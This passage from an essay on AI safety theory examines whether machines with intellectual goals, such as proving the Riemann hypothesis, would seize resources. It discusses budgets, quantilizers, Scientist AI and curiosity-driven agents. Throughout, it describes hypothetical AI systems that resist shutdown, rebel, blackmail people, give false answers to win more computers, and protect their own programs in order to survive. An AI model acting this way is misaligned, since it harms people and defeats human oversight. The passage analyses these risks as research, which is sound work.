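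A modest goal can also bring an agent into conflict with people who want to stop it. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips may find that the surest way to make them is to prevent anyone from interfering. It would need to do this only until it finished, but people might not survive even a short conflict with a superintelligence.

Answering the question does not undo what the machine did to answer it. A machine that has dismantled a planet to find a proof has no reason to reassemble the planet. It also has no reason to switch off any machines it built to gather materials, and they may keep gathering them after it has stopped.

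### Costs, deadlines and thresholds

The designers could make the machine pay for what it uses. Let *R* be the computing power it adds, measured in multiples of all the world's present data centres, and let λ be the price of one such unit. The utility function becomes

U = (1 if the machine ever settles the question, otherwise 0) − λ*R*

Suppose the machine already controls one unit and each doubling adds 0.01 to its chance of success. If λ is 0.001, the fourth doubling carries a penalty of 0.008, which is less than the gain, but the fifth carries a penalty of 0.016, which is more. The machine therefore stops at 16 times the world's data centres and does not go on to harness the Sun. If λ is 0.02, it doesn't expand at all.

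The right penalty depends on whether the machine has found a proof. A penalty of a billionth is enough to prevent further checks on a finished proof, but before there is a proof, it takes a penalty of more than 0.01 to prevent the first doubling. Designers who chose a penalty by watching the machine check finished proofs could set it millions of times too low. If they set it too high, the machine would give up on difficult problems.

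The formula also has to count all relevant consumption. If it counts only the computers the machine owns, the machine has a reason to use other people's, or to build a successor whose consumption isn't counted. Some harmful plans also need very little computing power. Blackmailing the owner of a data centre might take less than an honest search for a proof.

With a deadline, the machine gets a utility of 1 only if it settles the question by, say, the end of the year. After that, nothing it does can affect its utility, so it has no reason to run more checks or resist being switched off. Before the deadline, however, it can't make up for a shortage of computers by taking longer, so a machine that could otherwise have waited has an urgent reason to acquire more. If a search would take ten years on its present computers, a machine with a one-year deadline has no chance of finishing unless it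 gets ten times as many. A one-hour deadline might leave too little time to seize anything, but it would also be too short for solving most hard problems.

Designers could also tell the machine to stop checking once it is, for example, 99.9999 per cent confident in its proof. This would end the endless tests, but any remaining error would go uncorrected. It matters whether the machine has to reach the threshold only once or stay above it. A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, points out that an agent required never to let its expected utility fall below a threshold would blind itself or turn itself off once it got there, so that no new information could lower its estimate. Such an agent would avoid information even if getting it took no resources.

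### Agents that settle for good enough

Armstrong considers a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and aims for an expected total of nine. It meets this target once it is 90 per cent sure it has built ten. It doesn't turn the universe into paperclips or keep recounting the ones it has, so it looks much safer than a maximiser.

His objection is that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program could turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Unless others penalise maximisers, becoming one is therefore at least as good, by the satisficer's own standard, as remaining a satisficer. If the plan for reaching the target is complicated and rewriting the program is simple, rewriting may be the easiest way to reach the target.

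A commenter on Armstrong's post made the argument more precise with a game show. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine, so Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximiser. But she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a complete strategy in advance.

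If Sally had already expected nine, becoming a maximiser would have been one of many acceptable options. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers carefully ban such tricks, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. This seems too strong for targets that are easy to reach, because a satisficer may take a dangerous option but has no particular reason to prefer one.

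Suppose the Riemann machine has a 60 per cent chance of success with its present computers and accepts any plan with at least a 50 per cent chance. It may carry on with those computers or seize every data centre in the world, because both plans meet that threshold. Its behaviour depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. If the designers make it choose the one that uses the fewest resources, that rule provides most of the safety. If it instead requires a 95 per cent chance and only drastic plans reach that level, the rule can only select the least drastic of them.

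### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Another proposal is to build agents that don't search too hard for the best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, a design of this kind by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Her motivating example is a maximiser built to make money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those human mathematicians might follow, and a probability for each. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the original probabilities. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. If *q* is 1, it imitates the mathematicians, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to the original plans.

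Quantilization never makes a plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with. If one ordinary plan in a billion involves seizing other people's computers, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such a plan. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other method achieves a higher expected utility under the same limit on how much likelier any plan can become.

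However, the method limits good plans in the same way as bad ones. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof. To give it a good chance, the designers would have to lower *q* to about a trillionth, but the guarantee would then permit a quantilizer that is practically certain to seize computers. In terms of the earlier search for proofs, *q* = 0.001 is worth only about ten binary choices. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks at which ordinary plans succeed fairly often.

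The designers would also have to apply the limit to whole plans rather than to each decision. If a machine makes 100 decisions and picks from the better half of the options each time, it could make a particular sequence of decisions up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was among the original plans. Even then, if a few of the original plans have astronomically bad effects, multiplying a small risk by a thousand may be too much.

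### Tasks with a fixed budget

Drexler proposes building AI systems that carry out limited tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A proof service might get a thousand processors for a week and return a proof, some partial results or nothing. People would then decide whether the question was worth another week. In his 2019 technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that systems with bounded goals could together provide a comprehensive range of services.

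Small budgets can achieve a lot in mathematics, as OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 showed. For harder questions, people might renew the budget many times, and the total could grow very large. But at each renewal they could weigh the answer against everything else they care about, which the Riemann machine would never do.

A budget reliably limits a system only if the system treats it as part of the task. If the Riemann machine's owners gave it a thousand processors for a week, it would treat the limit as an obstacle and might spend some of the week trying to get around it. Drexler replies that not every intelligent system is a goal-seeking agent of this type. But he acknowledges that his approach would reduce the problems of controlling such agents but not solve them, and that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

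### Making a deal with the machine

If the owners already have a machine whose goal is to answer a single question, they could reduce its incentive to rebel by lending it more computers. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of answering the question with its present computers and would have a 73 per cent chance if it captured the Sun's whole output. If a failed rebellion would reduce its chance to zero, it should rebel only if it is more than about 27 per cent likely to win. A loan that raised its chance of answering the question to 30 per cent would raise this threshold to about 41 per cent, and one that raised its chance to 72 per cent would raise the threshold to nearly 99 per cent.

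A deal works best when the machine can be satisfied with few resources. Once it has a proof, the owners could offer to run 30 further independent checks, which would reduce a one-in-a-billion chance of error to about one in 10¹⁸. Even a slight drawback to seeking more resources would then be enough to stop the machine. No finite offer could satisfy a machine whose goal is to compute endless digits of pi, although a generous one might still make rebellion not worth the risk.

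How much risk the machine will accept depends on how useful it expects additional computers to be. Suppose again that each doubling of computing power adds 1 percentage point to its chance of success. A guaranteed thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, adds 10 percentage points. A gamble with an even chance of a millionfold increase or no increase also adds 10 points on average. The machine is therefore indifferent between the two, although the gamble gives it, on average, about 500 times as many computers as the guaranteed offer. If the owners improve the guaranteed offer slightly, the machine will take it. A machine that calculates pi, and expects its output to grow almost in proportion to its computers, would choose the gamble.

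The Riemann machine is cautious in this example only because it gets diminishing returns from more computing power. If it believes that nothing less than a millionfold increase will produce a proof, a guaranteed thousandfold increase is useless to it and it should gamble. The machine would also have to trust the owners to keep lending it the computers, and the owners would need some way to tell whether it was keeping the agreement. They could offer the least to a machine with a million years of work left, because no loan they could make would noticeably improve its chances.

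## Whether an intellectual goal is indifferent to the world

Penalties, deadlines and deals matter only if the machine has some reason to take things from people. A more basic reply to the argument is that it has no such reason, because a machine that cares only about a theorem doesn't care what happens to power stations or planets, and so would leave them alone.

This reply can mean either that the goal is world-indifferent, assigning no value to how the physical world is, or that the system is world-indifferent, meaning it doesn't choose its outputs by their effects. The Riemann machine's goal is almost world-indifferent, because it concerns only whether a proof turns up, which involves a tiny amount of matter. But the machine isn't a world-indifferent system, since it does whatever makes a proof most likely. A pocket calculator, which has no goal, is a world-indifferent system.

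### Places the machine doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine whether an agent would ignore the parts of the universe it doesn't value. The paper is partly a response to Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, but also technology, such as the means of reaching a distant region. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the *n* regions:

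U = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. To fit the Riemann machine into the model, let region 1 be a memory chip, which is worth 1 if it holds a valid proof at the end and 0 otherwise. Every other region, including the one where people live, is worth 0 in any state.

The agent may still have a use for those regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it preserves whatever resources the agent puts in and produces new ones at some point. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but return it later. Their formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because it requires every step to preserve the resources put in. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

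"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves three theorems. One shows that if the agent has a best plan that leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, then at least one best plan extracts resources from that region. The agent can add the cheap lunch to its original plan, which still works as before, and nothing it values changes. This theorem shows only that the agent may take the resources, because leaving them alone could be just as good.

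The second theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. If resources from the region make possible a plan that is better than anything the agent could do without them, then every best plan extracts resources from that region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ*u*, the agent still extracts resources whenever doing so gains it more than Δ*u* elsewhere.

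Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's own region has ten bits, all 0, and it wants as many of them as possible to be 1. People live in another region of ten bits, all 1. If the agent uses only its own region, it can burn five bits to change the other five to 1s. If it burns all the bits in the people's region instead, it can change all ten of its own to 1s.

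For every two bits the agent burns in the people's region, it gains one 1 in its own. It therefore leaves their region alone only if it values each 1 there at least half as much as each 1 in its own. Even then, the region is safe only because the people's bits already happen to be 1s. If the people preferred some pattern of 0s and 1s, an agent that valued 1s in their region would burn the 0s or change them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it would leave at most one 0. An agent that cares about what happens in a region therefore protects the people there only if it also wants roughly what they want.

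### When the agent would leave a region alone

The theorems allow for several cases in which the agent takes nothing. Extracting the resources may take more effort than they are worth. The resources may not make any better plan possible. Or the agent may value the region's present state more than anything it could gain by using the region up.

The second case could apply to the Riemann machine. If it can find a proof with its own computers, it can reach the maximum utility of 1 without touching the region where people live. But if a cheap lunch is available there, some of the best plans involve stripping that region, and the machine has no reason to prefer the harmless ones. If it needs the region's resources to find a proof, and they would be enough, every best plan involves taking them.

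A real machine wouldn't know in advance which of these situations it was in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient. Such an agent could write down a proof without searching for one. They suggest that a model of more limited agents might reveal further incentives, such as acquiring computing power and learning logical truths that are hard to compute. These are the incentives at issue in the Riemann story.

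The *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* uses the Riemann hypothesis as its example and argues that an agent that wants a proof will also want lots of computronium. The paper's theorems support this only if we assume that more computing would make a proof more likely. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad lists the paper among several attempts to formalise the idea that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The paper shows something narrower but still useful, which is that an agent's indifference to a place doesn't stop it from taking resources there if they would help it.

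Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reply to the claim that there is plenty of energy elsewhere. Anyone who argues that the agent would spare the Earth has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources as well. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. A machine that starts out on Earth would have this energy close at hand.

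A machine that already controlled the Sun would gain very little energy from living matter. All the living matter on land contains about 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in around 40 microseconds, so the machine might well not collect it. This wouldn't help anyone, though, because a machine that captured all the Sun's light would leave the Earth in the dark. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, what the agent does in one region affects other regions only through the agent's resources. They accept that real physics has no such boundaries, and here the simplification makes the agent look safer than it would be.

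Like Bostrom, they expect such an agent to cooperate with people only while cooperation brings it more than force would, so having a goal that is indifferent to the world does not by itself make the agent safe for people.

### Making beliefs fit the world

The reply is more promising if it is about how the system works. An agent that wants paperclips tries to change the world to get them, whereas one that wants the truth tries to change its own beliefs to match the world. Wanting the truth might therefore seem to give an agent no reason to rearrange planets.

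Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, explain it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man wrote "butter" on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Desires are like the shopping list, and beliefs are like the detective's notes.

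Konek and Levinstein apply this to degrees of confidence. They distinguish between being in a certain state of belief and the act of adopting it. Let *c*(*w*) be the agent's present probability that *w* is the way the world is, and let *I*(*p*, *w*) be the inaccuracy of a set of confidence levels *p* if the world is *w*. The expected inaccuracy of the state is

Σ *c*(*w*) · *I*(*p*, *w*)

The expected inaccuracy of the act is

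Σ *c*(*w* ‖ *p*) · *I*(*p*, *w*)

where *c*(*w* ‖ *p*) is the probability that the world would be *w* if the agent adopted *p*. The formulas differ only in these probabilities. The formula for the act gives the agent credit for making the world easier to be right about, and the formula for the state doesn't.

On their view, epistemic rationality (rationality in what one believes) depends only on the formula for the state. They compare the alternative to buying your partner socks for her birthday and then giving her a pill that makes her want socks. This may match the present to her wishes better than paying attention to her would, but it does so in the wrong way.

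### Accuracy as something to bring about

The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a case in which the two formulas lead to different choices. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her confidence that the first child is there is *x*, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *x*/2. Emily has to choose how confident to be about each of the eleven children, and she cares only about accuracy. Her inaccuracy about each child is the squared difference between her confidence and the truth, as in the scoring rule for an accuracy goal.

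Suppose that her confidence about each of the ten matches the chance that the child will come out.

| Emily's confidence that the first child is there | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Expected inaccuracy about all eleven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Emily believes her eyes, she is right about the first child but can only guess about the others, which adds 0.25 to her inaccuracy score for each. If she persuades herself that the first child isn't there, she is completely wrong about that child but exactly right about the other ten. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. With four children in the summerhouse, her expected total inaccuracy would be 1 whatever she believed about the first child, so taking the bribe improves her expected accuracy only if there are more than four. Konek and Levinstein point out that taking the bribe in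 this case is best only on some measures of accuracy, but that a similar case exists for any measure.

Greaves concludes that epistemic rationality isn't a matter of bringing about accurate beliefs, or at least that the most popular theory that treats it this way fails. Konek and Levinstein reply that Emily would be irrational to hold the beliefs that the bribe requires, although adopting them would be the best action for someone who cared only about accuracy. After taking the bribe, she knows that being certain of all eleven children would match the facts. But if she then adopted those beliefs, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected inaccuracy would rise from 1 to 5.

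Selim Berker discusses a more realistic case, adapted from one by Richard Fumerton. An atheist scientist applies for a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She is a hopeless liar, so she will get the money only if she really comes to believe in God. The grant would let her do research that would give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones. Berker thinks these benefits clearly don't make it epistemically rational for her to believe in God. He rejects the approach of explaining what people ought to believe by whether it promotes outcomes such as true belief. ACLS's *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), a summary of his project, calls this approach a "consequentialist consensus".

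The arithmetic is the same as in Emily's case. If there is no God, the scientist's certainty that there is one adds 1 to her inaccuracy. If the grant lets her settle questions on which she is now 50 per cent confident, each answer subtracts 0.25. Adopting the false belief therefore lowers her total inaccuracy if the research settles more than four questions.

But the scientist gains accuracy in a different way from Emily. Emily's belief changes the facts that it helps her to be right about, whereas the scientist's belief gets her money for equipment, which she uses to discover facts that were already true. She is acquiring resources for an epistemic end, and the belief is only a condition of the grant. If another funder offered the same grant to atheists, she could have all the benefits without the belief. If she cared only about accuracy and could safely steal the equipment, the same calculation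 would favour theft.

Under Konek and Levinstein's formula for states, her belief would be irrational. The formula doesn't cover whether she should apply for grants or steal equipment, because those are actions. They make a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. We can work out how much accuracy to expect from building it, but this is a practical evaluation, whatever the agent cares about. Under ordinary decision theory, an agent that cares only about accuracy should take whatever actions produce the most of it.

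An agent whose goal is to have accurate beliefs is not indifferent to the world. Its beliefs should fit the world, but its goal is for the world to contain accurate beliefs, and it can act to bring this about. If a particle collider would make its beliefs more accurate, it has reason to build one and, if nothing else matters to it, to take whatever the collider requires.

Philosophers disagree about what the formula for states can justify. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that expected utility in epistemic utility theory differs from the ordinary practical kind, which makes it harder to borrow arguments from decision theory. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that researchers have confused two different projects that share a name. The same confusion could matter in engineering, because "make the system's beliefs as accurate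 as possible" could describe either formula, and only one of them gives the system a reason to act on the world.

### An AI system that only estimates probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without having goals about it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

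The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose that an AI agent wants to run a new program in a power station, and someone asks Scientist AI whether this will cause serious harm. On a theory that it considers 90 per cent likely, the chance of harm is 1 per cent. On another, which it considers 10 per cent likely, the chance is 60 per cent. The answer is

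0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069

or about 7 per cent. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have answered 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is above some threshold. They also want it to help human scientists with their research.

The system is meant to be indifferent to the world because its outputs don't affect the standard used to score them. Given the data and the initial probabilities of the theories, each question has one correct answer. The designers train the system to get as close to that answer as possible, and it can't raise its score by making an event more likely. It also can't choose among equally correct answers to serve some other purpose. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect such a system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, as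 its estimates approach the correct ones. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Suppose such a system has no proof of the Riemann hypothesis and estimates a 95 per cent chance that it is true. An agent with an accuracy goal and the same confidence would expect an inaccuracy of 0.0475, which it could reduce to zero by finding a proof or a counterexample. This would give it a reason to look for more computers. Scientist AI would report 95 per cent and stop, because it doesn't compare this answer with what it could achieve by acting. People could still use it to look for a proof, for example by having another program suggest steps and asking Scientist AI which were most promising. But they would decide how long to continue.

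### Whether training could give it goals

The plan depends on training that produces the intended system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training selects a system for how well it performs, not for how it works inside, so a system that performs well could be pursuing a goal its designers never chose. It might give honest probabilities almost all the time but give a false one when that would get it more computers.

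Bengio and colleagues can reply that any exception makes the system less accurate, so enough training should remove it. This is a good reply about a perfectly trained system, but in practice the penalty for an exception could be tiny. If the system gives a dishonest answer to one question in a million, its average inaccuracy rises by at most a millionth. Training might not detect such a small difference, even if the millionth question is whether to connect the system to a weapons factory. The designers would need evidence about the dangerous questions in particular, which a good average wouldn't provide.

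Scientist AI's training still differs from training an agent to achieve things, because a predictor trained on fixed data isn't rewarded for the effects of its outputs. Training an agent directly rewards those effects, so it encourages the behaviour that the argument about resources predicts. Scientist AI might acquire goals by accident, but its designers wouldn't give it any on purpose.

### Predictions that change what they predict

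Even a system without goals can affect the world through its answers. Greaves gives an example of a belief that makes itself true. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so if he is certain, he will make it.

Konek and Levinstein's two formulas again give different results. Bob's expected inaccuracy if he adopts a confidence of *y* is *y*(1 − *y*), which is lowest when *y* is 0 or 1. For someone who cares only about accuracy, being certain of falling is therefore just as good as being certain of reaching the other side. By the formula for states, every level of confidence is acceptable, because whatever Bob believes will match his actual chance of reaching the other side.

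A public forecast can work in the same way. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50 per cent. If the forecast is higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would both be correct once published, but the expected inaccuracy is 0.0475 for the first and only 0.0099 for the second, because the outcome is closer to certain. An agent that wanted accurate forecasts would therefore have a reason to publish the higher one, even though doing so would almost certainly ruin the bank.

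A world-indifferent system has no such reason, but it might still publish the 99 per cent forecast. If it learned from earlier cases in which alarming forecasts had come true, it could arrive at that number without trying to bring anything about, and the depositors would still lose their money.

One remedy is for the bank's managers to ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, to which the answer is 5 per cent. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a version of this for training. A system would receive a score only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody read its answer, so it could never improve its score by influencing people. But its answers would describe a world in which nobody has read them, and people usually ask for forecasts because they intend to act on them.

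For some questions, no published forecast can be right. Konek and Levinstein imagine an insecure boss who is certain to promote Alice if she is less than 50 per cent confident of being promoted, and certain not to otherwise. Whatever Alice believes, she can see that a different belief would be more accurate. A forecasting system would have the same problem if the boss based the decision on its published forecast. It could still describe how the boss would react to each possible forecast, which would be more useful than any single number.

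### Who chooses the experiments

Scientist AI learns from data, and someone has to decide which data to collect. Inquiry most clearly involves action when making this decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that epistemic norms mainly govern states of belief but also cover activities such as gathering evidence. For example, deciding whether to build a particle collider requires considering the consequences of building it.

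People could ask Scientist AI to estimate how much they are likely to learn from each experiment on a list, since this is another question about probabilities. They would then choose an experiment themselves, taking into account its cost and its risks to others.

But suppose an engineer adds a short program that always runs the experiment with the highest estimate. The predictor is unchanged, but the combined system now has a knowledge-maximising goal that neither part has alone, because it chooses the actions with the highest predicted gain in knowledge. If the program can choose only from three approved experiments, this may be harmless. If it can consider any plan, the highest-rated one might be to take over a data centre.

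The guardrail could reject plans that were too likely to cause harm. This would protect people if it estimated that likelihood well and its definition of harm covered what they cared about. The protection would then come from that definition rather than from the goal's indifference to the world.

Another objection is commercial. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act, and choose their own data and calculations, will learn faster and be more useful than systems that only answer questions. If he is right, companies would have a strong reason to add the engineer's program, and a Scientist AI could be safe but still lose out to more dangerous systems. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a Scientist AI could supervise agents, since a guardrail can be useful even if other people build agents anyway.

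### Whether it still has a goal

The argument that an intellectual goal leads to seizing resources concerns agents that choose the option with the highest expected utility. If Scientist AI works as intended, it doesn't choose its outputs this way, so the argument doesn't apply to it. It would give the same estimate even if a different one would persuade its owners to buy it a thousand more computers.

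The system also doesn't have a final goal in the sense used so far, because it doesn't rank its possible outputs by what they would bring about. We could still say that its goal is to give accurate probabilities, just as we might say that a thermometer's goal is to show the right temperature. But a thermometer does nothing to improve its position on the wall, and we can't infer anything about instrumental goals from this use of the word. Like the detective's notes, the system's outputs can be correct or incorrect, but the system has no tendency to seek the means of making them correct.

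This makes Scientist AI an alternative to the Riemann machine, but it doesn't show that a machine that wanted a proof would be harmless. It would be hard to tell the two systems apart by asking them about mathematics, since both might give the Riemann hypothesis a 95 per cent chance of being true. They would differ only when an answer could affect how much computing power the system giving it had.

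## Curiosity and the pursuit of all knowledge

Unlike Scientist AI, which would answer questions without trying to achieve anything, a knowledge-maximising agent would actively seek answers. A proof gives the Riemann machine a stopping point, but this agent has none because it has no list of questions to finish. Its effect on the world would depend on how its designers define learning, and researchers have proposed several definitions that lead to very different behaviour.

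### Learning measured in bits

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau described an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. Unlike many learning agents, it needs no reward from outside. It starts with a list of theories about how the world works, gives each a probability, and acts to find out which is true.

The usual measure of the agent's uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

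H = −Σ p(*t*) · log₂ p(*t*)

The sum runs over every theory *t*. If the agent is certain of one theory, H is 0. If it considers eight theories equally likely, H is 3, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single out the true one. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, defines information gain as the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. The expected gain from an action *a* is therefore

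IG(*a*) = H − Σ P(*o* | *a*) · H(after *o*)

where the sum runs over every observation *o* that the action might produce.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that an icy moon has an ocean under its surface, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. A radar scan gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Whatever the scan shows, the agent will then be 90 per cent confident of one answer. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

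| Action | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- |
| First scan of the moon | 0.53 bits |
| Second, independent scan of the same moon | 0.21 bits |
| First scan of another moon | 0.53 bits |
| Tossing a fair coin | 0 bits |

The agent can learn at most 1 bit about the first moon, however many times it scans it, so if every scan uses the same resources, it should move on to another moon. Nobody can predict the coin toss, but the result doesn't help the agent choose between theories, because every theory on its list assigns heads the same probability.

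Orseau's original agent looked for observations it couldn't predict, so it would have had trouble with a coin toss. This approach works well in a world without chance, where a surprising observation always rules out some theories. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that in a world with real randomness, noise distracts this type of agent from finding out which theory is true. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore defines an agent that maximises expected information gain. It shows that this agent doesn't treat noise as information, learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

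These agents are idealized, with unlimited computing power, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them no information. A definition that covers mathematical discoveries has to allow for an agent that can't work everything out.

### Learning as compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers a definition for agents with limited computing power. The agent stores everything it has observed and looks for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

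*r* = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

C is the length of the encoded history. Both programs have to encode the same history, since otherwise the agent could seem to improve just by switching to simpler data.

Schmidhuber's example of a discovery is Newton's law of gravity, which is short but makes observations of falling apples much easier to compress. Suppose a record of falling apples takes up 10 million bits. If stating the law takes 1,000 bits and the record then shrinks to 2 million bits, the reward is 7,999,000 bits. The agent can collect this reward only once, and it then finds more apples of the same type boring.

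On this account, something is interesting only while the agent is still finding shorter descriptions of it. A dark room is boring because the agent soon has the shortest possible description. A screen of random noise is also boring, because no description will ever be much shorter than the data.

Schmidhuber says this drive motivates pure mathematicians, among others. In one version of his measure, the agent adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. A theorem that made a calculation a million times faster would then be worth about 20 bits, compared with nearly 8 million for the apples. An agent with this goal might neglect mathematics unless a theorem also helped it compress its observations.

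Information gain remains difficult to estimate efficiently on hard tasks, according to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022). Some researchers instead reward a system for improving its predictions, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). A real curious machine would probably pursue an approximation of this type, which might reward things its designers don't regard as learning.

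### The delusion box

An agent that can change its own observations may succeed more easily by doing so than by studying the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box between an agent and its surroundings, which the agent can program to pass observations on unchanged, alter them, or replace them with any others. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

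| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal | Yes, if this is quicker than achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories as possible | Not consistently |

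They calculate that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once its confidence that the box exists rises above 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. Here *r* is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents want nearly opposite things. In the moon example, the prediction-seeker could program the box to show plain ice forever and would then predict every observation correctly. The knowledge-seeker would learn nothing from that picture, because it would see plain ice whether or not the moon had an ocean, so it has to look at the real moon.

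Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker strictly applies only to an ideal version that already knows how its world works, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The phrase "not consistently" also allows the knowledge-seeker to try the box occasionally, perhaps to find out what it does.

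Other goals can also protect an agent from a delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wants a valid proof to exist would then see that a picture of a proof isn't enough. But the model has to be accurate. The paper's example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

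### Staying alive to learn

Ring and Orseau next suppose that the outside world can rewrite the agent's program. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has set the box to show the maximum reward, the only remaining danger is that something will change its program. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best behaviour for this agent is exactly the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive.

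The prediction-seeker also has to survive to go on making correct predictions, but it can't see threats from inside the box. To look for them, it has to watch the real world, where some of its predictions will be wrong. One suggestion for the goal-seeking agent, which has a similar problem, is that it might first find a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A prediction-seeker could do the same. Once safe, it might need few instruments and little energy, but the threats would include people who could switch it off.

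The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its program, which it needs to choose experiments intelligently. An agent that wants only to survive, by contrast, may permanently stop exploring after a bad experience. If one action briefly deletes its program, for instance, it may never try that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless. A knowledge-seeker would sometimes take the risk. Suppose it expects to gain 100 bits over the rest of its existence, and an experiment would raise this to 110 if it survived. If it would gain nothing when destroyed, the experiment is worthwhile as long as the risk of destruction is below about 9 per cent.

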